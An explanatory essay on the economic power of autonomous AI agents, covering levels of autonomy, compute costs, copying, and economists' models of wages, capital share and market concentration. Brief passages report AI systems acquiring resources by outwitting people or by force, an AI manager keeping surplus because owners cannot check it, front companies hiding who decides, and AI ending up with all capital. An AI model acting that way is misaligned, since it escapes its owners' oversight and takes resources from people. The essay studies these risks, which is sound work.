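# The economic power of autonomous AI systems and the role of data and computing advantages

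## What economic autonomy means and what advantages machines have

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as browsing the web, writing code or making payments, with little direction at each step. Most agents today run on a large language model, which is software trained on huge amounts of text to produce text and commands. Economists have mostly studied AI as a tool that people use in production. But Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that developers now aim to build a system that could be given $100,000, told to turn it into $1 million on a retail website, and left to do the planning, buying and selling itself.

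If such systems come to do a large part of the world's work, somebody or something will hold the resulting economic power, meaning the ability to command resources and set the terms on which others work, trade and live. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) warn in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* that competition will push companies to automate labour and cede control to AI systems, possibly ending in mass unemployment and dependence on those systems. That warning covers several outcomes, and it helps to ask who would hold the power in each. People in general might hold it, as customers who pay less or as workers and citizens who keep their bargaining position. The firms and shareholders that own the models, data and machines might hold it. For example, when a trading program earns a fortune for a bank, the bank gains the power because it owns the money and the program does not. Or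 AI systems might hold it themselves, steering money towards ends that no person chose.

AI systems cannot own property under current law. Hadfield and Koh observe that people and companies can hold property, sign contracts and go to court because states register and identify them, but no such arrangement exists for AI agents. They discuss two ways to fill this gap. A state could require every agent to have a registered principal, a person or firm legally accountable for what the agent does. Or it could treat agents somewhat like corporations and let them sue and be sued in their own name, which would require them to have assets that a court could seize. Even without legal title, an AI could build up property on behalf of its owner or act through a front company, as Sotala (2012) notes in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*. With a front company, the owner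 on paper would not be the one making the decisions.

### Degrees of autonomy

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for the remote control of undersea equipment. Car makers and regulators use a similar scale for self-driving. For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They name five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple job.

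A small online shop illustrates the degrees of autonomy. At the lowest level, software forecasts sales and suggests prices, and the owner places every order. At the next level, an agent drafts orders and price changes and carries them out once the owner approves. With more autonomy, the agent has a budget, say $5,000 a month for stock, and needs approval only to spend more. This is close to what Feng and colleagues call the approver level, where the user can specify beforehand which actions need approval. At the highest level, a system runs the shop, keeps the profit and spends it on more stock, advertising or computing power, and nobody is entitled to take the money out.

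Requiring an owner to approve every order may protect the owner less than it seems to. Feng and colleagues worry about rubber-stamping, where users stop paying attention and approve whatever appears on the screen. They also note that an agent that can earn revenue after one easy approval poses much the same risk as one that needs no approval.

Scales of autonomy don't measure how the shop that keeps its profits differs from the others, because they cover who makes the decisions and not who receives the money. At the highest level of Feng and colleagues' scale, the user can only watch the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, but may still own everything the agent earns. AI systems would hold economic power for themselves only if they controlled both the decisions and the proceeds. Most agents are far from that. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and scales,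 notes that most are not fully autonomous even in the narrower sense of acting without human approval.

### Models, compute and non-rival goods

A model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. Training sets those numbers by adjusting them repeatedly as the model works through its data. Running the trained model, to answer a question or operate a shop, is called inference. Both need compute, the processing power of specialised chips. In *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, Epoch AI, a research institute that follows trends in AI, counts compute in equivalents of one standard chip, the Nvidia H100, and divides its uses into research, training and inference.

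Those uses compete for the same chips. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* gives a very rough guess that a developer uses 60% of its compute to serve customers, 30% to train the next model and 10% for experiments. A developer that wants to run thousands of AI researchers must take the chips from one of these uses. The article argues that it should run none if their ideas are no better than the best human researcher's.

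Economists call a good non-rival if many people can use it at once without using it up. A model's weights are non-rival, as a recipe is, because a million shops can run the same model at once. Computing time is rival, since an hour on a chip used by one shop is unavailable to the others. The owner of a non-rival good can still shut others out, as a developer does by keeping its weights secret, whereas anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model. Since training is a large fixed cost, a secret model also favours the firm that can spread that cost over the most customers.

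### Speed, constant work and copying

Two lists of the advantages of machines have shaped much of the later discussion. Sotala's paper surveys the advantages of "digital minds", which include both AI and hypothetical computer simulations of human brains. The philosopher Nick Bostrom lists ten advantages in chapter 3 of *Superintelligence* (2014), and AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints his list. Both lists predate today's language models, and Sotala calls it an open question how far the advantages could be realised.

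Speed is the most obvious advantage machines have. Sotala calculates that a mind 10% faster than an equally skilled rival gains more than an extra month every year. Bostrom notes that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while processors run at about two billion cycles a second. Speed helps in markets where the first to respond wins the sale. An AI agent can match a competitor's price cut within seconds, while a human manager might not see it until the next morning.

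But Bostrom's comparison is between components, and finished work depends on its slowest part. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering. If a fraction *f* of a job can run on many processors at once, then *n* processors speed up the whole job by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*).

If nine tenths of a job can be divided among a thousand processors, the job runs just under 10 times faster, because the remaining tenth takes as long as before. An agent running a shop faces a similar limit. If shipping takes up half the time between choosing a new product and selling it, even an infinitely fast agent can only halve that time. Extra processors may still make the agent more thorough, for example by letting it compare thousands of suppliers where a person would ring three.

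People often slow AI systems down. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) says that when users give AI tools one command at a time, the tools spend most of their time waiting for the next one. An owner who insists on approving each order therefore gives up much of the machine's speed and loses ground to rivals who don't. This is an example of the competitive pressure that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

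Agents also do not tire. Bostrom notes that brains tire after a few hours of work, and Sotala adds that people get bored, procrastinate and burn out. A shop with an agent can answer customers at three in the morning and renegotiate with a supplier in another time zone. It gains less from the extra hours if the warehouse is shut and nobody is buying, and it pays for compute whenever the agent runs. Long unattended runs are also risky because, as Feng and colleagues point out, simple errors can compound over many steps when no user intervenes.

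Copying is the advantage with the largest economic consequences. Raising a child in the United States cost between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years, by the figures Sotala used, and most people take two to three decades to start productive work. A digital worker can be copied quickly, and the only cost is the hardware to run it on. Sotala follows the economist Robin Hanson in explaining how this affects wages. Owners profit from each new copy that earns more than its hardware costs, so they keep adding copies until the price of that kind of work falls to the cost of the hardware. People who sell the same work then have to compete with that price. Who gains depends on competition among the owners. If several firms offer equally good copies, most of the benefit goes to customers and chip suppliers. If only one firm has the model, it can stop adding copies earlier, which keeps the price above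 the hardware cost, and take the difference as profit.

Copies might also work together better than people. Bostrom imagines a "copy clan" of near-identical programs that share a goal, without the conflicting aims found in any large human group. Sotala connects this with Mancur Olson's work on free-riding. Each member of a large group is tempted to leave the effort to the rest, but a copy with no interests of its own would not be. This description probably doesn't fit language models. Hadfield and Koh cite work disputing that such models have stable preferences at all, and add that copies make correlated mistakes. When a thousand human buyers misjudge a product, many of their errors cancel out, but a thousand copies may all over-order the same thing on the same day. Someone must also divide the work and combine the results, a problem that could hold back even millions of virtual researchers,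 according to a July 2026 report by Phil Trammell listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*.

Another objection is that AI should be compared with a company rather than a single worker. Sotala reports James Bach's argument that corporations, governments and universities are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual, so AI would add to their power without changing its nature. Sotala replies that an organisation can add people but cannot make them think faster, that it loses efficiency as it grows, and that small groups inside it can capture it for their own ends. Bach's point is still relevant to who holds power, because it suggests that existing organisations will be the first to benefit from digital workers.

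### Weights, context and storage

Machines can store large amounts of information exactly. Bostrom puts human working memory at four or five items and cites an estimate that an adult brain holds about a billion bits, roughly a hundredth of what fits on a cheap smartphone. A shop agent could in principle keep every invoice and every customer message, word for word. It would not necessarily use them, because the word "memory" covers three different things.

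The weights hold what the model learned in training. They let it read an invoice in Portuguese, but they normally stay fixed once training ends, so they contain nothing about yesterday's deliveries. The context is the text the model can attend to at one time, such as its instructions, the conversation so far and any documents it has opened. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) test agents' workloads at a context of one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words. Storage is everything kept outside the model, in files and databases. It can be as large as the owner likes, but it affects the agent's behaviour only after the agent searches it and brings the result into the context.

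Suppose a supplier writes in March that its crates will hold ten fewer items until June, and the agent reorders in May. To get the quantity right, the agent must have saved the message in March and must now look for such a message without any sign that one exists. The search has to find it among thousands of others, even if the supplier wrote "carton" and the agent looks for "crate". The text then has to fit into the context, and the model has to give it more weight than the older price list next to it. If any of these steps fails, the message has no effect on the order. Agents running real businesses have lost track of their own orders and rules in this way, even though they had plenty of disk space.

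Making the context larger is a partial but expensive remedy. While a model works, it keeps intermediate results for every token in its context in very fast memory beside the chip. In *The AI Memory Wall*, eli5defi calculates that a mid-sized model needs about 131 kilobytes per token, which comes to some 16 to 17 gigabytes for a session of 128,000 tokens and about 131 gigabytes for a million. Agents use this memory heavily because they reread the same text at each step. Downing (2026), in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, reports that agents account for 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, against 1.4 trillion for people, and that most of what agents read is text they have already seen. Epoch AI estimates that fast memory made up 63% of spending on AI chip components at the end of 2025, up from 52% in early 2024. Keeping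 ten years of correspondence in a model's context therefore costs much more than storing it on a disk.

The difference between weights, context and storage also affects pooled learning. Bostrom describes a billion copies of a program that synchronise their databases every hour, so that each knows what any of them has learned. A chain of shops would gain a great deal from this, because when one branch discovered that a supplier waters down its paint, all of them would stop buying from it. Hadfield and Koh also expect firms to duplicate improvements across all their agents, whereas a human firm has to train its managers one by one. But Bostrom warns that transferring memories directly requires a standard format. With current models, the discovery about the paint either goes into a shared file, where each agent has to find it, or waits until the developer next trains the model. Shared files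 and training can also spread false beliefs.

### Buying more workers

Sotala writes that the main limit on the number of digital minds is the available hardware, which they could buy legitimately out of their earnings. A shop can add a second AI agent within minutes by renting more compute, if any is available, whereas hiring a second human manager requires advertising, interviewing and training.

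There may not be enough computing power for an agent to buy. Four chip designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, took more than 90% of the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory and of a key packaging process in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Even so, Sevilla finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. In a shortage, even an agent with money depends on whoever already has the chips.

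A person who works 40 hours a week for 50 weeks works 2,000 hours a year, while an agent that runs without a break works 8,760. Two estimates can be combined to give a rough price for an agent's time. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on the most capable models. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, calculate that selling a fifth of the total compute at current prices would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. Dividing the low revenue figure by a fifth of the low number of agents, and the high figure by a fifth of the high number, gives a price of about $18 to $45 for each hour an agent runs.

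| | Hours a year | Equivalent full-time workers, by hours | Yearly cost at current prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 2,000 | 1 | a salary |
| One agent | 8,760 | 4.4 | $160,000–390,000 |
| A thousand copies | 8.76 million | 4,380 | $160–390 million |

Making the thousand copies costs almost nothing, but running them costs as much as a large company's payroll. The shop's owner would pay $36,000 to $90,000 for 2,000 hours of an agent's time, which is about an ordinary salary. These are prices to customers, and the hardware may cost its owner less. Epoch AI finds that the cost of a given level of performance has dropped about 13-fold a year since 2023. If that continued, the thousand copies would cost $12 to $30 million a year from now. But a shop whose competitors adopt a newer model would have to pay that model's price to keep up.

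An agent may also do far more in an hour than a person, since agents can be much quicker, or it may produce work that somebody has to redo. An earlier Epoch AI estimate compared the tokens that AI systems process with those a person gets through in a day of reading, thinking and writing. It arrived at 7 million digital workers, but only for tasks that AI could already do. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the organization tried six models on its own staff's tasks, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met its standard for an employee. Running more copies of these models would have produced more work without improving its quality.

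Li and Bye leave open whether buyers will want so many hours by the end of 2027, or whether the new hardware will produce a glut of agents. The answer matters a great deal to the owners of AI. If compute stays scarce, whoever holds the chips can set the price of an agent's work. If there is a glut, the price falls, and the shop and its customers keep more of the gain.

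## Economic models of people and machines competing for income

The price of an hour of an AI agent's work matters to anyone who sells the same work, but it is not enough to determine what people in general will earn. To study that, economists divide the means of production into labour, which is people's work, and capital, which is everything else used in production, from a barber's scissors to a data centre. How income is divided between workers and owners of capital depends on how easily firms can replace labour with capital.

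A common formula for this is

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and a is the weight of capital in production. The number r sets the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − r). If wages rise 10% relative to the cost of equipment, and firms respond by using about 20% more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 2. In a competitive economy a worker earns what the last worker hired adds to output. The labour share, the part of income that goes to workers, is then (1 − a)L^r divided by aK^r + (1 − a)L^r.

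Suppose a is one third and the economy starts with one unit of capital per worker, so workers receive 67% of income. Capital per worker then grows a hundredfold, while technology and the number of workers stay the same. The table gives the results for four elasticities. Everything except the labour share is shown as a multiple of its starting level.

| Elasticity | Output | Labour share | Wage | Owners' total income |
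|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 99.5% | 2.2 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 67% | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 16 | 17% | 4 | 40 |
| Infinite | 34 | 2% | 1 | 100 |

If capital grows a hundredfold and the elasticity of substitution between machines and people is 0.5, the extra machines are nearly useless without people to work them. Owners compete for workers, and their income falls to about a fiftieth of its former level. If the elasticity is 2, the labour share drops from two thirds to 17%, but the wage quadruples because output grows sixteenfold.

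The labour share can therefore fall even as wages rise. Workers in the third row can buy four times as much as before, but the owners' income has grown fortyfold, so the owners can outbid them for anything in fixed supply, such as a house by the sea.

The wage does not fall in any of the four rows. When a model has only two inputs and doubling both doubles output, extra capital never makes a worker less valuable. For the wage to fall, the model needs another feature, such as machines learning to do the tasks that had made workers scarce, or people and machines competing for a third input such as land.

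### Trammell and Patel on capital after full automation

Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that, without strong redistribution, wealth tends to concentrate over the generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, published in December 2025, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel say they think this was not true in the past but probably will be in the future.

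They think the past resembles the first row of the table. Extra tools are of little use without more workers to use them, so when the rich accumulate capital, its return falls and wages rise. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the US economy. Capital's share of income in rich countries has also mostly stayed between 20% and 40%, although the measured labour share has fallen recently. Inventors also mostly look for ways to save labour, which suggests that labour is the scarce input.

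They expect this to change once machines are plentiful and can make every good or a close substitute for it. Adding robots would then no longer require adding workers. Capital would keep adding value as it accumulates, and its owners' share of income would approach 100%. This prediction is only about how income is divided. In a note added in January 2026, they say that people might still work in such a world and that wages might even be very high.

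If nearly all income comes from capital, the distribution of income follows the distribution of wealth. Trammell and Patel measure inequality by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. The richest 1% of households own 54% of those shares, and the bottom half own 1%. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in housing, and an ordinary house doesn't help make chips or robots. Even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return from then on, they think the Gini coefficient for income might settle at about 0.95. The highest on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

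Differences in how much people save and in the returns they earn would increase inequality further. Large investors can buy into fast-growing private companies that are closed to small savers, and private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Rising wages would no longer correct the gap. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, importing machines that make their workers more productive.

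Trammell and Patel conclude that a global and steeply progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme. The tax has to be global because robot factories can be built anywhere. An investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries could respond to a tax increase in one by sending all new investment to the other. She would have twice as much capital there after about a decade if the return is 5% a year, and after at most a year if it is 100%.

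They would tax large inheritances most of all. People seem to care less about what their heirs receive than about their own future spending, so an inheritance tax should discourage saving less than other taxes on capital. They acknowledge that taxing capital would reduce growth more than it does today, since growth would then depend on saving. They also discuss a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue returned to everyone in equal payments. In a simple model, this tax would avoid the loss of growth, but it would not stop the ownership of capital from concentrating.

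### Returns, taxes and property rights

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) grants that capital's share of income may rise a long way but doubts that it would reach 100%. As long as people remain worth hiring for something, it could reach 100% only if capital grew without end. Savers will keep adding capital only while the return covers depreciation plus a reward for waiting, which he puts at 3% to 5% a year.

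In the example with an elasticity of 2, whether the labour share goes to zero depends on depreciation. If the starting capital is worth one year's output, its return begins at 33% a year, drops to 13% after the hundredfold increase, and can never go below 11%. If capital depreciates by 5% a year and savers want 3% for waiting, they need a return of 8%, so capital grows for ever and the labour share goes to zero. But AI hardware goes out of date quickly, and Albrecht considers a loss of 30% a year plausible. Savers would then need 33%, and accumulation would stop almost as soon as it began. Rapid progress also lets each dollar of saving buy more computing power, which would encourage accumulation. Albrecht does not claim to know which effect would be larger.

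His other objection is that workers might end up paying the capital tax. If savers insist on a fixed return after tax, people build less capital, which raises the return before tax. In the same example, a tax that takes a sixth of all capital income raises the required return before tax from 13.3% to 16%. The capital stock shrinks by about four fifths, and the wage drops from 4 times its original level to 2.2 times. Workers would be worse off even if the government gave them all the revenue. A global tax does not prevent this, because savers can still spend their money even if they can't avoid the tax by moving it abroad.

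This is a serious problem for the decades in which wages still matter, but less so in the world that Trammell and Patel describe, where wages are a tiny share of income and most people would depend on transfers anyway. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, argues that such a rich economy could keep everyone in comfort with a very small tax, provided that someone could still enforce it. He also disputes that inequality itself would be the problem, saying he would happily live on a thousand times his present wealth while other people owned galaxies.

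Mowshowitz mainly objects that the essay assumes people will survive, remain the main owners of capital, be able to invest sensibly among minds far quicker than theirs, and have their property claims respected by everybody at any scale. The technology analyst Ben Thompson, whom he quotes, finds it odd that AI would become so capable and still be subject to human control and to property law as it stood in 2025. Mowshowitz adds that AI systems instructed to seek the best returns would get them. He expects AI systems to end up with all capital if the law lets them own it, and to find it hard to do business if it does not. The researcher Jan Kulveit, whose reply Mowshowitz endorses, also expects the human share of capital to fall to roughly zero.

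Most economic models assume that courts and police enforce contracts, so they cannot be used to predict whether property rights would last. There is some historical reason for doubt, since states have often seized the wealth of groups that were rich but had little power. But many of the institutions that would have to abandon human property rights also protect the companies that own the AI systems, and those companies would have strong reasons to defend the rules, at least for themselves.

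### Korinek's economy of humans and machines

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, dropped the assumption that only people can hold resources. He calls the machines in his model artificially intelligent agents. According to Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, such an agent behaves autonomously, senses its surroundings, acts on them and pursues a goal, but need not be conscious.

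Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, treats people and machines as the same kind of entity. Both absorb resources, whether food and housing or electricity and spare parts. Both supply work, and both grow or shrink in number according to what they absorb. Economists normally call what people absorb consumption and what machines absorb investment. Korinek's equations make no such distinction. In the simplest version, output is

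Y = T^α (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1 − α)

where T is an input in fixed supply, such as land or energy, and α is its share of income. L_h and L_m are the amounts of human and machine labour, and A_h and A_m are their productivities. Since the formula adds the two kinds of labour together, a machine can replace a person in any job at a fixed rate.

Suppose that α is one third and that machines multiply the total supply of labour by a thousand, while the number of people stays the same. Output and land rent both rise a hundredfold, making landowners much richer. The wage falls to a tenth because a thousand times as much labour now works the same land, so people who live on wages become much poorer.

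The wage can also fall below what a person needs to live. Machines, like copies of a digital worker, multiply until the last one earns only its upkeep. If a machine does the work of ten people and costs as much to maintain as two people, competition pushes the human wage down to a fifth of subsistence. In this model, people can no longer live on their wages once machines do more work than people per unit of upkeep. Thomas Malthus described a similar process in the eighteenth century, with a growing human population in place of the machines.

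Whether people starve depends on who owns the scarce input, in this case land. If people own all the land, they collect rent on top of their wages and can live very well, while each machine gets just enough to keep running. Korinek remarks that people might then own the machines, or the machines might be "emancipated but broke". Their legal status makes no difference, because they have no surplus income for an owner to take. If machines own all the land instead, people live on a wage that may not feed them. Korinek finds that an economy without people could work perfectly well, with machines producing for other machines. He rejects the common belief that production must eventually stop if people have no money to spend.

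*Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018) describes how machines might come to own resources. They could start with an endowment, or accumulate resources by being more productive and more patient than people. They could also gain resources outside the market, by outwitting people or by force, and the paper gives computer viruses as a present-day example. An AI that runs a company for its owners might, as human managers sometimes do, keep more than its upkeep because the owners cannot check what it does.

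Korinek proves that if machines become ever more productive, human wages and human numbers eventually shrink to nothing, with three exceptions:

- Machines have no property rights, so people keep everything beyond the machines' upkeep.
- Machines have no use for the scarce inputs that go into human goods.
- Machines cannot do without some good that only human labour can produce.

He proposes guaranteeing people a subsistence income, reserving some resources for them, or steering technology. In an earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017), Korinek and Stiglitz found that under plausible conditions governments could compensate the losers with taxes that do not distort the economy.

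How soon people would feel the fall in wages depends on how scarce the fixed input is. Trammell and Patel put the share of world income that goes to natural resources at about 5%, far below the one-third in the example. With α at 0.05, a thousandfold increase in labour lowers the wage by 29% instead of 90%. The share could stay low for a long time and still approach 100% if robot factories and solar panels eventually covered the planet. Particular inputs can run short much earlier. For example, demand from data centres has made memory chips scarcer, which has affected phone buyers.

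Korinek (2019) also looks for signs of such agents in the present economy. His talk slides, *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, relabel the US national accounts for 2018 to show people absorbing 68% of domestic spending and machines absorbing 18%, in the form of investment. He regards large technology companies as early examples of artificially intelligent agents because they absorb growing amounts of resources and their shareholders have limited control. But people still owned the machines in those accounts and decided what to spend on them, so the 18% measures spending on equipment and provides little evidence about whether equipment has any power over people.

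### Comparative advantage and its limits

Many economists would answer Korinek with the principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo set out two centuries ago. Two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose an AI agent can write 100 product descriptions or settle 100 complaints in an hour, and a shop assistant can write one description or settle 20 complaints. For each complaint the agent settles, it writes one fewer description. The assistant gives up only a twentieth of a description per complaint, so the shop gains if it leaves the complaints to the assistant and uses the agent for writing.

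The example also shows how little the assistant might earn. Her hour saves 12 minutes of the agent's time, so the shop will pay her no more than those 12 minutes would cost. At current prices of about $18 to $45 for an agent's hour, that is $3.60 to $9. If the price fell 13-fold in a year, as the price of a given level of AI performance has done recently, her hour would be worth 28 to 69 cents. Comparative advantage guarantees that she is worth hiring at some wage, but that wage may be too low to live on, which is Korinek's point about subsistence. But if training her and correcting her mistakes takes more than 12 minutes of the agent's time, she isn't worth hiring at all.

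In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin discuss the common comparison of people after advanced AI to ants. Even a far superior being might trade with ants, because time it spends on work they could do is time it cannot spend on something better. This argument applies only if the being's time is scarce. The cheaper and more plentiful computing power becomes, the less the being will pay to save some.

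*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, March 2026) reaches a much bleaker result about trade. It models a group of agents, human or artificial, who pass a fixed sum of money among themselves. Each agent decides once and for all what fraction of its money to spend on its own products and what fraction on other agents' products. Each agent's payoff is its long-run benefit per round, which depends on how much money keeps coming back to it.

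Two agents will trade only if each finds the other's products worth at least twice as much per dollar as its own. Suppose that B spends all its money on A's products. If A buys nothing from B, A ends up with all the money and spends it on itself. If A instead spends everything on B's products, each holds half the money in the long run. A then has half as much to spend, so B's products must be worth at least twice as much per dollar to make up for it. The same reasoning can favour a worse supplier over a better one. In one of the paper's examples with three agents, a buyer does best to buy nothing from a supplier who offers 9.8 units of benefit per dollar and to buy from one who offers 1, because the worse supplier spends half its money with the buyer and the better one spends only 1%.

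Cai and colleagues then consider two powerful AI systems and two people, where either AI offers every buyer more per dollar than either person does. The AI systems never buy from the people, since they get more from themselves or from each other. A person who buys from an AI therefore never gets that money back and eventually runs out. So the people trade only with each other and gain nothing from superintelligence.

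This result assumes that the benefit per dollar never changes. In an ordinary market, people who could not sell anything would lower their prices until some of their work became the cheapest on offer, and comparative advantage would apply again. The model also leaves out people who own an AI and receive its earnings. The danger is still real for people who have neither capital nor anything to sell to the AI economy, because their money flows out and does not come back. But the people in this model are no worse off than before the AI systems arrived, whereas in Korinek's model they are worse off because the machines also take the land.

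### Weak links

People might also keep high wages if some essential tasks stay hard to automate. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model production as a chain of tasks in which a weak link limits total output. A factory with perfect robots still produces nothing if its parts do not arrive. In the production function, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1.

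When that elasticity is 0.5 and each task that machines have not taken over keeps the same number of workers, output follows Amdahl's law, and the remaining human tasks limit the gain from better machines. Unlimited improvement at half of all tasks only doubles output, while at 90% of tasks it increases output tenfold and at 99% a hundredfold. Almost all income then goes to the people who do the remaining tasks, because the output of the other tasks is worthless without theirs.

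Jones and Tonetti base their forecast on US history. They calculate that the productivity of capital at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labour. At that rate, machines' productivity relative to people's rises by a factor of about 2.4 in 30 years. Automation helps because it moves tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve fast. The figure is still uncertain, as an earlier abstract, printed in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), put a similar gap at 5 points. Jones and Tonetti attribute around half of past economic growth to automation, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026).

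Even so, their model predicts that growth will accelerate gradually rather than explode suddenly. Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) explains that growth speeds up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. In Jones's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a post on the Bayesian Investor blog by someone who heard Jones present this work, calls it too cautious. The post predicts growth of at least 30%, mainly on the assumption that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine.

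The dispute about speed matters a great deal for wages because weak links protect people only while some essential task still needs them, and they protect mainly those who can do that task. A translator who has lost her work to software gains little from a shortage of electricians unless she can become one. Once machines can do every task, the low elasticity of substitution between tasks no longer protects workers.

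### Restrepo on wages after full automation

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist and member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, studies what happens after that point. He assumes that artificial general intelligence can do any job with a finite amount of computing power, and that computing power then grows without limit. He divides all work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, must expand for the economy to keep growing. The economy can keep growing without more supplementary work, which may include crafts, hospitality and live performance.

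He proves that machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, either alone or alongside people. Comparative advantage doesn't prevent this. If only people did some bottleneck task, the amount done would stay fixed while everything else grew, and the economy would gain by using computers for it too. The economy may leave some supplementary work to people, because doing it with computers would cost more than it is worth.

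From then on, a worker is worth the computing power that her work saves. If replacing a nurse takes a certain number of chips, her wage approaches what those chips could earn elsewhere. Her wage can be high if the job takes a lot of computing, but it stops growing with the economy. People who do supplementary work earn less than the computing cost of replacing them, because otherwise automating their jobs would be profitable.

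In Restrepo's model, the labour share of income goes to zero because it cannot exceed the share of human brains in the total of human and machine computing power. He cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second for one brain, or roughly 10^26 to 10^28 for everyone alive. He puts the capacity of all the world's computers at 10^21, so people are still far ahead by this measure. If machine capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, it will catch up in 12 to 17 years. He cites a long-run limit of 10^54 for machine capacity, next to which human labour would be negligible.

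Yet Restrepo also finds that total wages end up higher than they were before AI. He imagines sending a small cross-section of workers to a zone without AI, where they produce what they used to. If they were earning less than that in the new economy, moving them would raise total output. A competitive economy already arranges its workers in the most productive way, so they cannot be earning less. This holds for workers as a group, but many could still earn less than before. Wages in an occupation may drop overnight if AI's abilities improve in sudden jumps, but they change gradually if progress is limited by computing power.

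The argument fails if production needs anything besides labour and computing power. A zone without AI would need land and energy, and would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo replies that the total income from wages, land and other scarce inputs would still rise. That total also rises in Korinek's example, where the wage falls by nine tenths while rents rise a hundredfold, but the increase helps only people who own land. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing its returns.

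Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, are less confident that workers would gain. They point out that Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, whereas people today would move from partial to full automation. Wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert part of a job. They also question whether workers would still be paid what their work is worth if the owners of AI gained overwhelming political power.

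## Why data and computing power may concentrate value

Whether the owners of AI could gain that much power depends partly on how many of them compete. Several features of the technology favour a small number of firms, starting with the cost of building a model.

### Fixed costs and the number of users

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, divide the cost of a model into three parts. Pre-training, the long first round of training on general data, is a large fixed cost that a developer pays once per model. Fine-tuning, a shorter round that adapts the model to a particular use such as health advice, is a smaller fixed cost for each use. Running the model costs a little every time someone uses it. They cite estimates that the computing power to train Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023 and that such spending had been growing about threefold a year. At that rate,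 training a frontier model in 2026 would cost nearly $4 billion.

Suppose two firms each spend $4 billion a year on training, and serving an ordinary user costs $60 a year in chips and electricity.

| Cost per user, per year | 10 million users | 500 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Training | $400 | $8 |
| Running the model | $60 | $60 |
| Total | $460 | $68 |

If both firms charge $120 a year, the larger one makes $26 billion and the smaller one loses $3.4 billion. The smaller firm would need about 67 million users to break even. If it instead matched its rival's training spending of $8 per user, its training budget would be only $80 million, and its model would probably be much worse.

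The gap shrinks when running costs are high, as they are for agents that work for hours. If the average customer's agent uses $2,000 of compute a year, the totals become $2,400 and $2,008, so the smaller firm's costs are only 20% higher instead of almost seven times as high. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that AI is moving toward higher running costs because reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) improves models mainly by enabling them to make good use of longer outputs, which cost more every time the model runs. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast, and that there is little data on how this kind of training scales. Both could be right if customers keep moving on to longer and harder tasks as the old ones get cheaper.

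How much customers pay also matters more than how many there are. If 10 million engineers each pay a firm $1,000 a year and use $500 of compute, the firm can cover a $4 billion training run and have $1 billion left over.

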